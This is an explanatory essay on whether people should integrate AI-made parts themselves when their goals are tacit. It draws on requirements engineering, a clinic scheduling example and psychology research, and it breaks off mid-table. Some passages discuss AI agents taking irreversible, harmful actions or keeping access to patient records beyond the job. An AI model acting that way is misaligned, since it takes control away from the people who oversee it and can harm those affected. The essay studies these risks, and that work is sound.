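# Should people keep the integration step when they cannot put their goals into words?

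## What does it mean to keep integration in human hands?

In human integration, AI systems produce the pieces of a job, and a person chooses among them, decides how they connect, resolves conflicts between them, and accepts or rejects the whole. This arrangement addresses an old problem with delegation, which is that people often cannot fully describe what they want made. Some of what they want seems too obvious to mention, some is hard to put into words (psychologists have studied why), and some is still undecided. Tacit intent is whatever a person wants but has not stated, for any of these reasons.

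The difficulty matters more now because people can hand over the entire job. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a given goal over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 software jobs based on real ones from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agents started from an incomplete request, asked a simulated client questions, and then built the software with no further help. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed every acceptance test on 67 of the 100 jobs, and the weakest passed on 39. The simulated client was another AI with a complete set of requirements to answer from. A real client with tacit intent has no such document, so even the best model would probably succeed less than 67% of the time for such a client.

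People who delegate to AI already try to make up for what they leave unsaid by writing more. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to describe a months-long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. The descriptions for AI averaged 346 words and those for colleagues averaged 175. Participants expected an AI to follow the letter of an instruction and miss its spirit, while they trusted a colleague to work out requirements that one of them called "unspoken and probably unexplored". Nobody gave the descriptions to an AI to carry out, so the study is evidence of what people expect of AI but little evidence of what AI would have done. Even a longer description will not contain a requirement that the person has not yet explored.

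### A clinic's appointment system

Suppose a small clinic wants new appointment software with eight features: booking, reminders, cancellations, a waiting list, the staff rota, billing, patient records and reports. The manager knows the clinic thoroughly but has never designed software.

A requirement is something that must be true in the world for the manager to be satisfied, whether or not anyone has written it down. One might be that no patient travels in for an appointment that no longer exists. A specification is a description of the wanted result, given to whoever does the work before the work begins. The software engineer Michael Jackson drew a similar line: Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, placed requirements in the world and not in the machine. A theatre wants no seat double-booked, and it can state that wish without mentioning a computer. His "specification" is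 narrower than the one here, since it covers only what happens at the boundary between machine and world. He wrote the relation between them as

E, S ⊢ R

where E is a set of facts about the world, S the specification and R the requirement. If E holds and the machine satisfies S, then R follows. At the clinic, S might be "send a text when an appointment moves", R "the patient knows about the change", and E "patients read texts at the number on file". Software can satisfy S perfectly and still leave patients in the wrong place, because E was false or because somebody misjudged R.

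A part is a piece of the work small enough to describe and judge separately. Each of the eight features could be a part. Scope is the number of choices in a task that matter to the person, regardless of how long the task takes. Converting twenty thousand old records to a new file format may take a computer all weekend but involve almost no choices the manager cares about, while the rules for late cancellations might take an hour to program and involve a dozen.

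Those rules also show why the parts do not simply add up. Here are three descriptions that a sensible manager could write:

- Reminders: every night, queue a text for each patient with an appointment the next day, to go out two hours beforehand.
- Cancellations: a patient may cancel at any time, and the slot becomes free.
- Waiting list: when a slot becomes free, offer it to the next patient who wants an earlier one.

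On Tuesday morning Ms Ito cancels her three o'clock appointment. The waiting list offers the slot to Mr Brandt, and he takes it. Each feature works as described, but the system queued the reminder texts before Ms Ito cancelled. At one o'clock she gets a text reminding her to come at three, and Mr Brandt gets no reminder. She may well conclude that her cancellation failed, and turn up.

This happens in working clinics. *Why Patient Receive Reminders for Cancelled Appointments*, a support page from the orthodontic software vendor Tops Ortho, explains that the system queues reminders shortly after midnight, so a patient who cancels later that day can still receive one. The vendor advises staff to tell the patient to disregard the message.

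Software engineers call such an effect a feature interaction. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defined it as a way in which features modify or influence one another in determining the system's overall behaviour. In one of her telephony examples, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has switched on Do Not Disturb. When Alice calls Bob, Carol's phone rings anyway, because Do Not Disturb does not apply to forwarded calls. The interaction is implicit in how the features combine, so a reader who checks the descriptions one at a time will not find it. Wayne, in *Feature Interaction Bugs*, notes more generally that a system can be broken even when every part works correctly on its own.

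An experienced programmer would repair the reminder clash without asking anyone, and a good agent might too. Other clashes have no correct repair. Suppose the billing feature charges a fee for same-day cancellations, and Mr Brandt fills Ms Ito's slot ten minutes after she cancels. Should she pay? The clinic lost nothing, but a fee that depends on luck could seem unfair to patients. Zave gives a similar example from telephony. If Alice forwards her calls to Bob and Bob forwards his to Carol, a call for Alice should reach Carol if Bob is Alice's secretary, but not if Alice is only borrowing Bob's office.

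An agent could not settle such matters by copying successful clinics either, because organisations that fill free slots well follow different rules. Woodcock, Profeta and Siegel (2026), in *Automated Waitlists for Ambulatory Appointment Scheduling*, surveyed ten large US health systems chosen for how well their automated waiting lists filled free slots. Six of the ten let an offer expire when the next round of offers went out. Six offered same-day slots, five gave some groups of patients priority, and three restricted offers by insurance. The survey covered hospitals and cancer centres, not small clinics.

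### Four acts of integration

Integration is the work that turns parts into a whole, and it consists of four acts.

Choosing the parts means deciding what the system should contain and which version of each part to keep. The manager might try three drafts of the booking page and keep one, or drop the automatic waiting list because the clinic's patients are elderly and prefer a phone call. One engineer in the study by Petridis and colleagues saw much of a human colleague's value in picking which requirements to build first.

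Fixing the connections means deciding what passes between the parts and when. For example, whether Ms Ito gets her text depends on whether a cancellation reaches the reminder queue at once or only at midnight. Settling conflicts covers cases such as the late fee, where two parts each behave acceptably but someone has to rule on the combination. Accepting the whole means that someone decides whether the system is good enough for patients and can refuse to open it.

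Engineers of physical systems treat integration as a separate discipline. In its guidance to systems engineers, NASA describes it as assembling lower-level products into higher-level ones, managing the interfaces, and checking that the whole functions with no "adverse emergent behaviors". NASA also says that integration starts during concept development, long before there is anything to assemble, so a person who gets involved only when the parts are finished has missed much of it.

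### Three arrangements

The clinic could divide the work in three ways. Under human integration, AI produces the parts and the manager performs all four acts. Under full delegation, an agent receives the goal, produces the parts and integrates them itself. Under end review, the agent does the same work, but the manager then inspects the finished whole, keeping acceptance and giving up the other three acts. An afternoon of clicking through the finished system may be enough to reject it, but the agent has by then made many choices, and the manager sees only those that happen to come up while clicking.

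Programmers already work in versions of all three. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani (2026) describes "dark" factories, in which agents write and ship code that no human has read, and "lit" ones, in which people make the design decisions and read the code before release. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) warns that a person who inspects every line becomes a bottleneck, and prefers that people improve the instructions and checks that govern the agents. But people can keep the integration step without reading every line. The clinic's manager, for example, can judge the reminder feature by booking a fake appointment and cancelling it.

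The phrase "human in the loop" is too loose to tell these arrangements apart. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the human might set a goal, approve a plan, intervene midway or inspect the final product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) is more precise and names its levels after the user's role. A "collaborator" plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point, an "approver" responds when the agent hits a failure or needs consent, and an "observer" can read logs and press an off switch. Full delegation fits the approver and observer levels. Human integration is closest to the collaborator level, but the person alone makes decisions that a collaborator would share with the agent.

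*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) models how much the timing of a person's reviews matters. The person has an intended result, θ, which the agent cannot observe and which would take too much effort to write down beforehand. The agent produces one component at each of T stages, and the person can choose stages at which to review the work. Luo and Ding assume that the expected error of a new component grows with the number of stages since the last review, and that a review reduces the error of everything made since the previous review to a fraction κ of its size.

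Suppose the clinic's eight features are the eight stages, and each component's error equals the number of stages since the last review, one of the simple cases the model allows. With no review, the errors sum to 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36. For illustration, set κ at one half, so that each review halves the errors made since the previous one. One review at the end lowers the total to 18. One review after the fourth feature lowers it to 15, because the first four errors fall from 10 to 5 and the last four, made by a better-informed agent, add only 10. Reviews after both the fourth and the eighth feature lower it to 10. A single early review gives a lower total than a single late one unless a review removes more than about 62% of the error. These sums leave out the reviewer's time, which in the model rises as the work grows and is therefore a further disadvantage of reviewing late.

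In one respect, the model makes delegation look better than it would in the clinic, because it fixes θ from the start and so leaves out a manager who finds out what she wants by seeing drafts. The agent also does all the revision and assembly in the model, while the person only gives feedback, so even the most closely supervised schedule falls short of human integration.

### Two reasons that can come apart

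People give two reasons for keeping integration in human hands. The first is quality, since the person gets a result closer to what they want. The second is control, meaning the person understands a capable system, can stop it, and has not given it powers they cannot take back.

The quality and control reasons are easy to confuse because they support the same choice in ordinary work. But if an agent reads the clinic's old emails, asks six good questions and builds exactly the system the manager would have wanted, only the control reason remains. The clinic now depends on software that nobody there understands, built by an agent that may still have access to patient records and the power to text every patient on the list. Conversely, a stubborn manager can keep every decision and end up with a worse system than the agent would have built alone.

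The control reason concerns what agents can do while they work, so a good finished product does not answer it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents can take wrong actions with harmful or irreversible consequences, and that people cannot reliably catch such errors by reviewing outputs alone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that if an agent acts irreversibly and asks afterwards, the person has only been notified and no longer has control. An AI that only hands over parts needs no access to the live system. Writers on AI safety have long debated a related choice between tool AI, which returns answers or parts for a person to use, and agent AI, which pursues a goal by acting itself. *What, if not agency?*, a 2025 essay on the ideas of a researcher named Sahil, describes the contrast as one between a robot superhero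 who fixes everything and an exosuit that a person climbs into.

### The claim and what would refute it

The case for human integration draws on the psychology of unstated goals, requirements and systems engineering, research into automation and the AI safety debate, rather than on a single founding text. Most of the authors it draws on were working on something else. The closest to an early statement is *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, a chapter of Frederick Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Brooks held that a system is easy to use only if its design has "conceptual integrity", and that such a design must come from one mind or a very few. Others can build the system, but "someone must control the concepts". He learned this on IBM's OS/360 operating system, where ten architects wanted ten months to write the specifications, three more than the schedule allowed. Brooks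 gave the job to a group of 150 implementers who promised to be on time. They finished three months late with worse specifications, and he estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging.

Brooks's argument only partly supports human integration. A single agent that designs the whole clinic system also counts as one mind in his sense, and it may produce something more coherent than a distracted manager would. His other premise is that the architect acts on the user's behalf and resolves every conflict in the user's interest. This favours the person, because the architect has to know what that interest is.

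In its strongest form, the claim is about tasks with wide scope where the person can recognise a good result but not describe it. On such tasks, a person who integrates AI-made parts will get closer to what they want than one who delegates the whole job, even with a review at the end, and will keep control that delegation gives away. The claim also holds that better AI will not remove this advantage, because the missing information lies with the person or does not exist yet. This is the boldest part of the claim, and without it, human integration might be useful only until AI improves.

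Two findings would refute or badly damage the claim. One is that agents infer intent well. If people with broad, half-formed goals were as satisfied with an agent's finished work as with work they had integrated themselves, the quality reason would fail, regardless of philosophical arguments about the limits of description, but the control reason would still hold. The results from Li and colleagues already make this finding plausible for requirements that a client can state when asked.

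The other is that human integrators catch nothing, which would do more harm because it would take away both reasons. Mitchell and colleagues note that users who must approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve, that people accept automated suggestions even when these are wrong, and that experienced developers assume code is correct once it passes its unit tests. A clinic manager who approves eight plausible features and their connections without checking them has performed the four acts in name only. It is hard to say how often real integrators behave like this. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or confined to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to observe people overseeing AI in their own jobs.

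## Why can people recognise what they want but not state it?

People find it easier to judge a thing when they see it than to describe it beforehand. The clinic's manager only has to notice that something is wrong with a draft of the booking page to reject it, but to specify the page she has to think of everything that could go wrong and put it into words. She may fail to do this for four different reasons, and what helps with one often does not help with another.

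### Four cases

Obvious intent is what the manager leaves out because it seems to go without saying. She would never write that the system must not text patients at three in the morning, because no receptionist would do that. She could state the rule in a sentence if anyone asked, so the omission is easy to fix with a question, a requirements interview before the work starts, or a builder who already knows how clinics run.

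Wordless intent is a goal that a person already has and applies fairly consistently but cannot describe. For example, she can read ten reminder texts and pick out the three that would alarm an anxious patient, but she cannot write a rule that would sort an eleventh. Pressing her for the rule may produce a wrong one, so it works better to have her sort examples.

Intent is unformed when a person has not yet decided what they want. For example, the manager of a clinic that has never had an automatic waiting list has no view on whether a patient who turns down two offers should drop to the bottom. If asked, she would make up an answer on the spot, and she might give a different one after watching the list run for a week. She needs to try out a version of the list and be free to change her mind afterwards.

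Intent is disputed when several people want different things. The doctors want gaps between appointments, the receptionists want a full diary, and the owner wants late fees. Each may be able to say so clearly, so this is not strictly tacit intent. It can look the same to whoever builds the system, because a manager who wants to avoid an argument will leave the matter vague in the specification. Better questions only reveal the conflict. The parties then have to bargain, or someone with authority has to decide.

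One decision can pass through several of these states. The decision about the fee for Ms Ito's cancelled appointment starts out unformed because nobody has thought about it, and becomes disputed once the manager and the owner form different views.

### Knowledge that people cannot tell

The classic account of knowledge that people cannot put into words comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that he could say he knew how to ride a bicycle but not how he kept his balance. A few years later he summarised the point as "we can know more than we can tell".

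Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on countless small movements of the handlebars without attending to them. Polanyi called the awareness of the road focal and the awareness of the movements subsidiary. He argued that people can describe what they attend to focally but are unsure or ignorant of whatever they know only by relying on it. Focusing fully on one of these details does not help, because the detail then loses the meaning it had within the whole.

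The same account fits the manager. When a reminder text strikes her as cold, she is attending to how a patient would feel reading it, and relying on its length, its word order and the missing first name. She can say that the text is cold, but perhaps not what makes it so. Polanyi called the joining of particulars into a whole "integration", but he meant something that happens inside one person's mind, so his use of the word is not a reason for anyone in particular to put a clinic's software together.

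The sociologist Harry Collins thought that "tacit" covered too many different things. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort, such as which doctor always runs late.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do without its owner being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle or finding a vein.
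- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language. A receptionist draws on it in judging which news is too serious to send by text.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins described relational tacit knowledge as the key to telling the three kinds apart. This is useful at the clinic too, because much of what looks mysterious in a manager's knowledge is relational and would come out if someone questioned the manager patiently. Obvious intent is mostly relational. Appointment software needs little somatic knowledge, so the wordless intent that matters for it is mostly collective, plus whatever is peculiar to the manager's own taste. Collins's scheme doesn't cover unformed intent, because it sorts only things that somebody already knows.

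### How well people report their own reasons

Nobody claims to have a formula for balancing on a bicycle, but people who are asked why they like something can nearly always give reasons, and those reasons can mislead. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often produce these reasons from general theories about why anyone would like such a thing, without observing what went on in their own minds.

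In their best-known experiment, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it. In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students still remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

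People also credited causes that had no detectable effect. In a study of 152 students who read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, only some were given a version with a passage about a baby's filthy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact the students reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it increased the impact. Such an error could do more harm in a specification than an omission. If the manager says she likes a draft for its colours, an agent may keep the colours and remove what she actually liked.

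Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and the stocking study has drawn heavy criticism. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that people were probably not responding to position. Shoppers tend to inspect goods one at a time from left to right. A shopper who prefers each new pair unless it is worse than the one before will end up with the last of four identical pairs, and she will be right to say that she judged by quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to a flat-hunter who picks the flat she saw on Thursday. Nobody would accuse the flat-hunter of being secretly swayed by the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. The objection seems right about the stockings, but it does less to explain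 the students who credited the crib.

Later work with better methods found that people know themselves more accurately than earlier work suggested. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films, which varied on nine attributes such as size or nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Participants also did better than observers who saw all their choices and were paid bonuses for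 accuracy, so they were probably not just guessing from their own behaviour. They were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes, and only 35% to 47% got this entirely right.

So people can often say what mattered to them, but the participants had two kinds of help that someone writing a specification does not get. Morris and colleagues had already named the nine attributes, while the manager has to think of them herself. Participants also reported their weights after making a hundred choices, whereas the manager has to write the specification before she has seen any booking pages. She might describe her taste very well after judging a hundred of them.

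### When describing gets in the way

Putting a preference into words might also change it. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate five strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of trained tasters. The details here come from the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The rankings of the students who wrote about their subject correlated with the experts' at 0.55, while the correlation for those who analysed the jams was 0.11, close to no relationship.

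In a second study by Wilson and Schooler, 243 students chose university courses, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion. Students who had to evaluate every attribute of every course also agreed less, and their task was much like writing a careful specification. Wilson and Schooler suggested that analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, and that rating many attributes makes the options look more alike than they are.

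The jam study is small. As The MIT Press Reader points out, most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have muddled their memories. Five students in an early version wrote their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to show much. Agreement with experts is also an odd measure of what a person wants, since a student who likes the cheap jam is not mistaken about liking it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) granted that a change of attitude after reflection is not harmful in itself and might leave people better informed, so they looked at satisfaction. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less happy with their choice a few weeks later.

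A related effect in memory for faces has much more evidence behind it. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a short film of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, and others did an unrelated writing task. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing.

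Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories and found a difference of only 4 points. However, their protocol put the tasks in the wrong order, with participants describing the robber straight after the film and then spending 20 minutes on a crossword before seeing the line-up. When 22 of the laboratories moved the crossword before the description, so that the line-up immediately followed the description, the difference was 16 points, and it was in the same direction in every laboratory.

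The effect is therefore real, but it depends on timing. Describing the robber may have made people more cautious rather than damaged their memory. When they made errors, they were less likely than people who had not described him to pick an innocent face, and more likely to say he was absent.

### Preferences that people build when asked

The robber had a face before anyone described it. A preference may have no such prior existence. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of bets like this one:

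- Bet A: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Bet B: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Bets A and B are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose A over B but put a higher price on B when asked to price each bet. If they had been reporting a fixed preference, they should have favoured the same bet both times. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the sums of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, using real payments, and got the same reversals.

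Slovic later concluded that people often construct a preference while answering the question, based on whatever the question makes prominent. But people who have drunk coffee every morning for years, for example, already know whether they like it. Construction matters most when the choice is unfamiliar or requires people to weigh different kinds of things against each other, as they do here with money and risk.

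The late fee is a choice of this kind. The manager will probably think about sums if someone asks her what the clinic should charge for a same-day cancellation, and about fairness if they tell her about Ms Ito, whose slot Mr Brandt filled within ten minutes. She could sincerely give two incompatible answers, neither of which she held beforehand. An agent that asks her questions therefore helps to shape her answers, however well it does on researchers' tests of question-asking. A draft shapes them too, so recognising what she wants is not a perfectly neutral method either.

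### From jam to a project that lasts months

Popular retellings have overgeneralised these results. Tasting jam takes minutes, and flavours are hard to put into words. But much of a clinic's system is already in words, as rules, deadlines and prices. The manager can also reread her description the next day, show it to a colleague and correct it. Participants in the experiments on jam and faces could not do that, and none were followed through months of work.

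They also don't show that she should stop analysing and trust her gut, so writing a specification is still worth the trouble. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues once reported that people choose better among complicated options after being distracted. In one of these experiments, 60% picked the best car after solving anagrams, against 25% after thinking it over. But a later experiment with almost 400 people, described in The MIT Press Reader, found that about 60% chose the best option however they went about it. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious* also found no benefit from distraction in its experiments.

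Two findings probably do carry over to long projects. First, people's stated reasons only partly predict what they will like, so a builder should test those reasons against their reactions. The line-up results weakly support asking the manager to react to a draft before she explains herself. Second, people construct preferences when they face unfamiliar choices. A long project contains far more of these choices than a jam tasting, and each decision can raise new ones, so if anything the problem should be worse there. This is an inference from short experiments and needs testing.

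### Machines that learn what nobody can tell

Polanyi's point once seemed to limit what computers could do, because programmers had to write rules and could not write rules that nobody could tell them. Lowney (2026) recounts in *The Rise of the Machine* that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed on these grounds that computers could never drive cars. Collins, who held that collective knowledge was the part no one could reduce to rules, made a similar prediction about driving, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers.

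The economist David Autor called the limit Polanyi's paradox. His *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) describes how engineers can get round it by building machines that learn from human examples and so infer rules that people apply without understanding them. For example, a machine can learn to recognise cats from enough labelled photographs, without anyone having to define a cat. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) describe machine learning as a whole as copying actions and implicit rules found in data. Lowney, in *AI and Body Knowing*, reads the recent progress of AI as vindicating Polanyi's account of how knowing works.

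A serious objection to the case for human integration is that it can easily assume an agent cannot produce what a manager cannot specify, which does not follow. Nobody has written down the rules for a kind but businesslike reminder, but a language model can write one because it has learned from a vast amount of text by people who knew how. It can learn from their writing even if they could not have explained how they did it.

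However, machines can learn from examples only when examples are available. In an essay on "Polanyi's revenge" in *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati notes that machines became good at perception only after the internet had made labelled data plentiful. How far the objection applies therefore depends on whether anyone has recorded examples of the kind of thing the manager wants.

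An agent can usually learn obvious intent from what people already do. For example, thousands of clinics avoid texting patients at night, and an agent can pick that up without being told. But it can't learn local facts from other clinics' data, such as that one patient's husband must not hear her voicemail. The clinic's manager can state that fact in one sentence. The "revenge" in Kambhampati's title is the habit of making machines learn from data even what people could tell them.

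Some preferences that people cannot put into words are widely shared, and others are private. What alarms patients in general is common knowledge, and learning systems have largely absorbed it. The manager's private taste appears only in her own record, such as the letters she has rewritten and the rotas she has rearranged. An agent that could read ten years of these might learn a good deal, and it could learn more by showing her drafts and noting which ones she kept. It would still depend on her judgement, but she could supply that without doing the integration herself. Her private preferences are therefore a stronger reason to keep showing her drafts than to leave the integration to her.

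Unformed intent is harder for a learning system, because nobody can record a preference that does not exist. An agent might often predict correctly what the manager will settle on by looking at managers like her. But if her eventual view depends on how the choice comes up, she may be able to sincerely reach any of several views, and the agent's draft will influence which one she reaches. More data about other people does not remove that difficulty. This does not mean she has to assemble the system herself, since she might form her views by using a finished one, provided it is still easy to change.

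When people disagree about what they want, they mostly lack the authority to settle it. An agent could learn what other clinics do about late fees, and it might even predict which compromise the doctors and the owner would accept. But someone at the clinic still has to adopt that compromise and answer for it to whoever lost the argument.

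## What has requirements engineering found about writing goals down?

Requirements engineering studies how to find out what a system should do and record it so that somebody can build it. Requirements engineers interview clients, watch them at work, write specifications and ask the clients whether the specifications are right. They have decades of experience describing systems that don't exist yet, which is the job that full delegation would give the clinic's manager. Nearly all of that experience comes from projects with human programmers, so it is better evidence about the people who ask for software than about AI that builds it.

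### How software can meet its specification and still fail

Michael Jackson's relation between facts, specification and requirement became a standard tool of the field after he and Pamela Zave developed it in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Requirements engineers usually write it with a D, for domain knowledge:

D, S ⊢ R

D replaces the earlier E, so R still follows if D is true and the machine satisfies S. R and D are both about the environment, the part of the world that the machine will join. Zave calls the environment "the only thing" that matters to requirements.

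D is necessary because a machine usually cannot detect the things that give it its purpose. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of a lock that should admit only authorised people. The lock can detect a password but not who is typing it, so the designer has to assume that staff keep their passwords to themselves. That assumption may hold in an office, but it fails in a care home where the residents share passwords because they cannot remember them.

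Here is how the formula might apply to the clinic's waiting list:

- R: When a patient cancels, somebody from the waiting list gets the slot, and the doctors still see everyone on time.
- S: When a patient cancels, text the first person on the list. Book them if they accept within half an hour, and otherwise text the next person.
- D1: Somebody on the list accepts in time and turns up.
- D2: Doctors with a full diary keep to time.

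If D1 and D2 are true, software that does S will achieve R. The manager writes down D1 because she worries about unanswered texts, but D2 never occurs to her. The doctors overrun most mornings, so D2 is already false, but nobody has noticed because the doctors catch up whenever somebody cancels. The new software fills the cancelled slots, and by four o'clock the doctors are an hour behind. The software sent every text as described, so it passes any test based on S, but it has failed to achieve R.

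She can now change S by leaving some cancelled slots empty, make D2 true by allowing more time for each appointment, or weaken R and let patients wait. A programmer could carry out any of these, but choosing between them is a decision about how to run the clinic.

Unstated assumptions have also contributed to deaths. Easterbrook describes an aircraft that should allow reverse thrust, which slows it after landing, only while it is moving on the runway. The control software cannot detect a runway, so the specification enables reverse thrust when sensors detect that the wheels are turning. This relies on the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw, and the flight computer did not detect the landing. The pilot could not engage reverse thrust in time, and the aircraft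 overran the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Easterbrook notes that several other factors contributed to the accident.

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that the program satisfies S, and that S together with D gives R. Validation means checking whether anyone has missed a requirement or got a fact about the world wrong. Easterbrook thinks a computer could in principle do the verification if people wrote everything down precisely enough, but that validation always involves judgement. Berry points out in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* that whether the formula holds in a given case is an empirical matter rather than a purely logical one, because D and R are about the real world. An agent that tests its own code against the manager's specification has therefore done only part of the verification and none of the validation.

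### Why specifying and building overlap

Easterbrook recommends describing the problem separately from the solution, but also says that people cannot fully do so in practice. The world changes during the project, and the client's ideas change once she sees a prototype. Studying the clinic harder and writing a better specification before building is therefore only a partial remedy.

*On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (Swartout and Balzer, 1982) gives two reasons why builders have to keep revising the specification. The first is physical limits. The paper's example is a machine that sorts packages by sliding them down a branching chute with switches. The natural specification sends every package to the right bin, but two packages can slide so close together that a switch has no time to move between them. Somebody then has to decide what should happen to the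 second package, a question that arises only when somebody works out how to build the sorter. The second reason is that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a specification by reading it.

Brooks (1986) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that deciding exactly what to build is the hardest part of making software, and that "the client does not know what he wants". He thought that even with an engineer's help, a client could not specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. He therefore recommended building prototypes and growing a system from a skeleton that runs from the first day.

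Brooks divided software work into essential tasks (designing and testing the concepts) and accidental ones (expressing those concepts in code). If accidental tasks take up a share *a* of the effort, removing them makes the work 1/(1 − *a*) times faster, so a tenfold gain requires *a* to be nine tenths. Brooks doubted that it was so high, and he predicted that AI would bring no revolution because the hard part was deciding what to say. That prediction now looks wrong, because he counted design and testing as essential and agents now do a good deal of both, as the freelance jobs in the study by Li and colleagues showed. His claim that clients must try versions before they know what they want still holds, because it does not depend on who writes the code.

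Nuseibeh (2001), in *Weaving together requirements and architecture*, based a way of working on this overlap. In his "Twin Peaks" model, developers work out the requirements and the architecture (the system's main components and how they communicate) together, moving back and forth to add detail to both. Each can rule out options for the other. Suppose the clinic's reminder feature copies the diary once a night. That architecture cannot support both same-day cancellations and accurate reminders, so the manager has to give one up or pay for a diary that every feature reads live. Once she has a live diary, she may realise that the doctors would like to see it on their phones.

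The model is meant for clients who will know it when they see it, a phrase Nuseibeh takes from the software engineer Barry Boehm. It summarises his and his colleagues' experience in industry, not an experiment. He makes exceptions for well-defined problems and strict contracts. Taylor (2001) suggested that problem size might matter too, because people can quickly think of many solutions to a small problem, or soon find one.

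Clients can also avoid specifying much of what they want by buying a finished product. Brooks observed that firms that had once insisted on custom payroll programs later bought standard packages and changed their procedures to fit. The programs had hardly improved, but computers had become so cheap that a custom program no longer seemed worth its price. A buyer can choose a package by recognizing one that suits her, but she has to accept somebody else's answers to questions she never considered. Cheap AI-written software might reverse this trend, and clinics that used to adapt to a package would then face those questions themselves.

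### Whoever assembles makes the discoveries

If requirements emerge during the assembly of a system, whoever assembles it will discover them. A manager who connects the cancellation feature to the reminders has to decide what happens to a text already in the queue. If an agent does this work instead, it will choose a reasonable answer and carry on. The manager then gets a working system and may never learn that there was a choice.

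This is a good reason to keep people close to the integration, but the engineers whose claims it relies on did not conclude that clients should do it themselves. In Brooks's account, a professional designer assembles the system, while the client tries the versions and reacts. Swartout and Balzer's two reasons also involve different people. The builder of the package sorter discovers that the switch is too slow, but the sorter's users are the most likely to notice a consequence that nobody foresaw. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers have an understanding of their program that no document can fully pass on, which would give the builder a further advantage.

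An agent would give the manager much of what Brooks asked for if it built a rough version every day, let her try it, and listed the conflicts it had resolved. One real weakness is that the list would omit any conflict the agent did not recognise as a choice. But if the manager had connected the features herself, she would also have missed the problem of doctors overrunning, because it would have shown up only when the system ran with real patients.

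Prototypes have gaps too. Brooks notes that they usually perform the main tasks but ignore exceptions and invalid input. Many of the clinic's clashes occur in exceptions, such as a cancellation that arrives when the reminders are already in the queue, so a manager could approve a prototype without seeing those clashes.

### Seven teams build the same program

In 1982, Boehm and two colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles compared specifying with prototyping. Seven teams of two or three students had ten weeks to build the same program, an interactive tool for estimating the cost of software projects. Four teams had to write a requirements specification and then a design specification before building the program. The other three had to demonstrate a working prototype by the middle of the project. The researchers tried out the finished programs and scored them.

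Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, report the results alongside those of a follow-up experiment at Aalborg University in Denmark. In the follow-up, two teams used both prototypes and specifications, choosing between them according to what seemed most likely to go wrong. The table gives averages per team, with quality scores out of 10.

| | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) | Mixed (2 teams) |
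|---|---|---|---|
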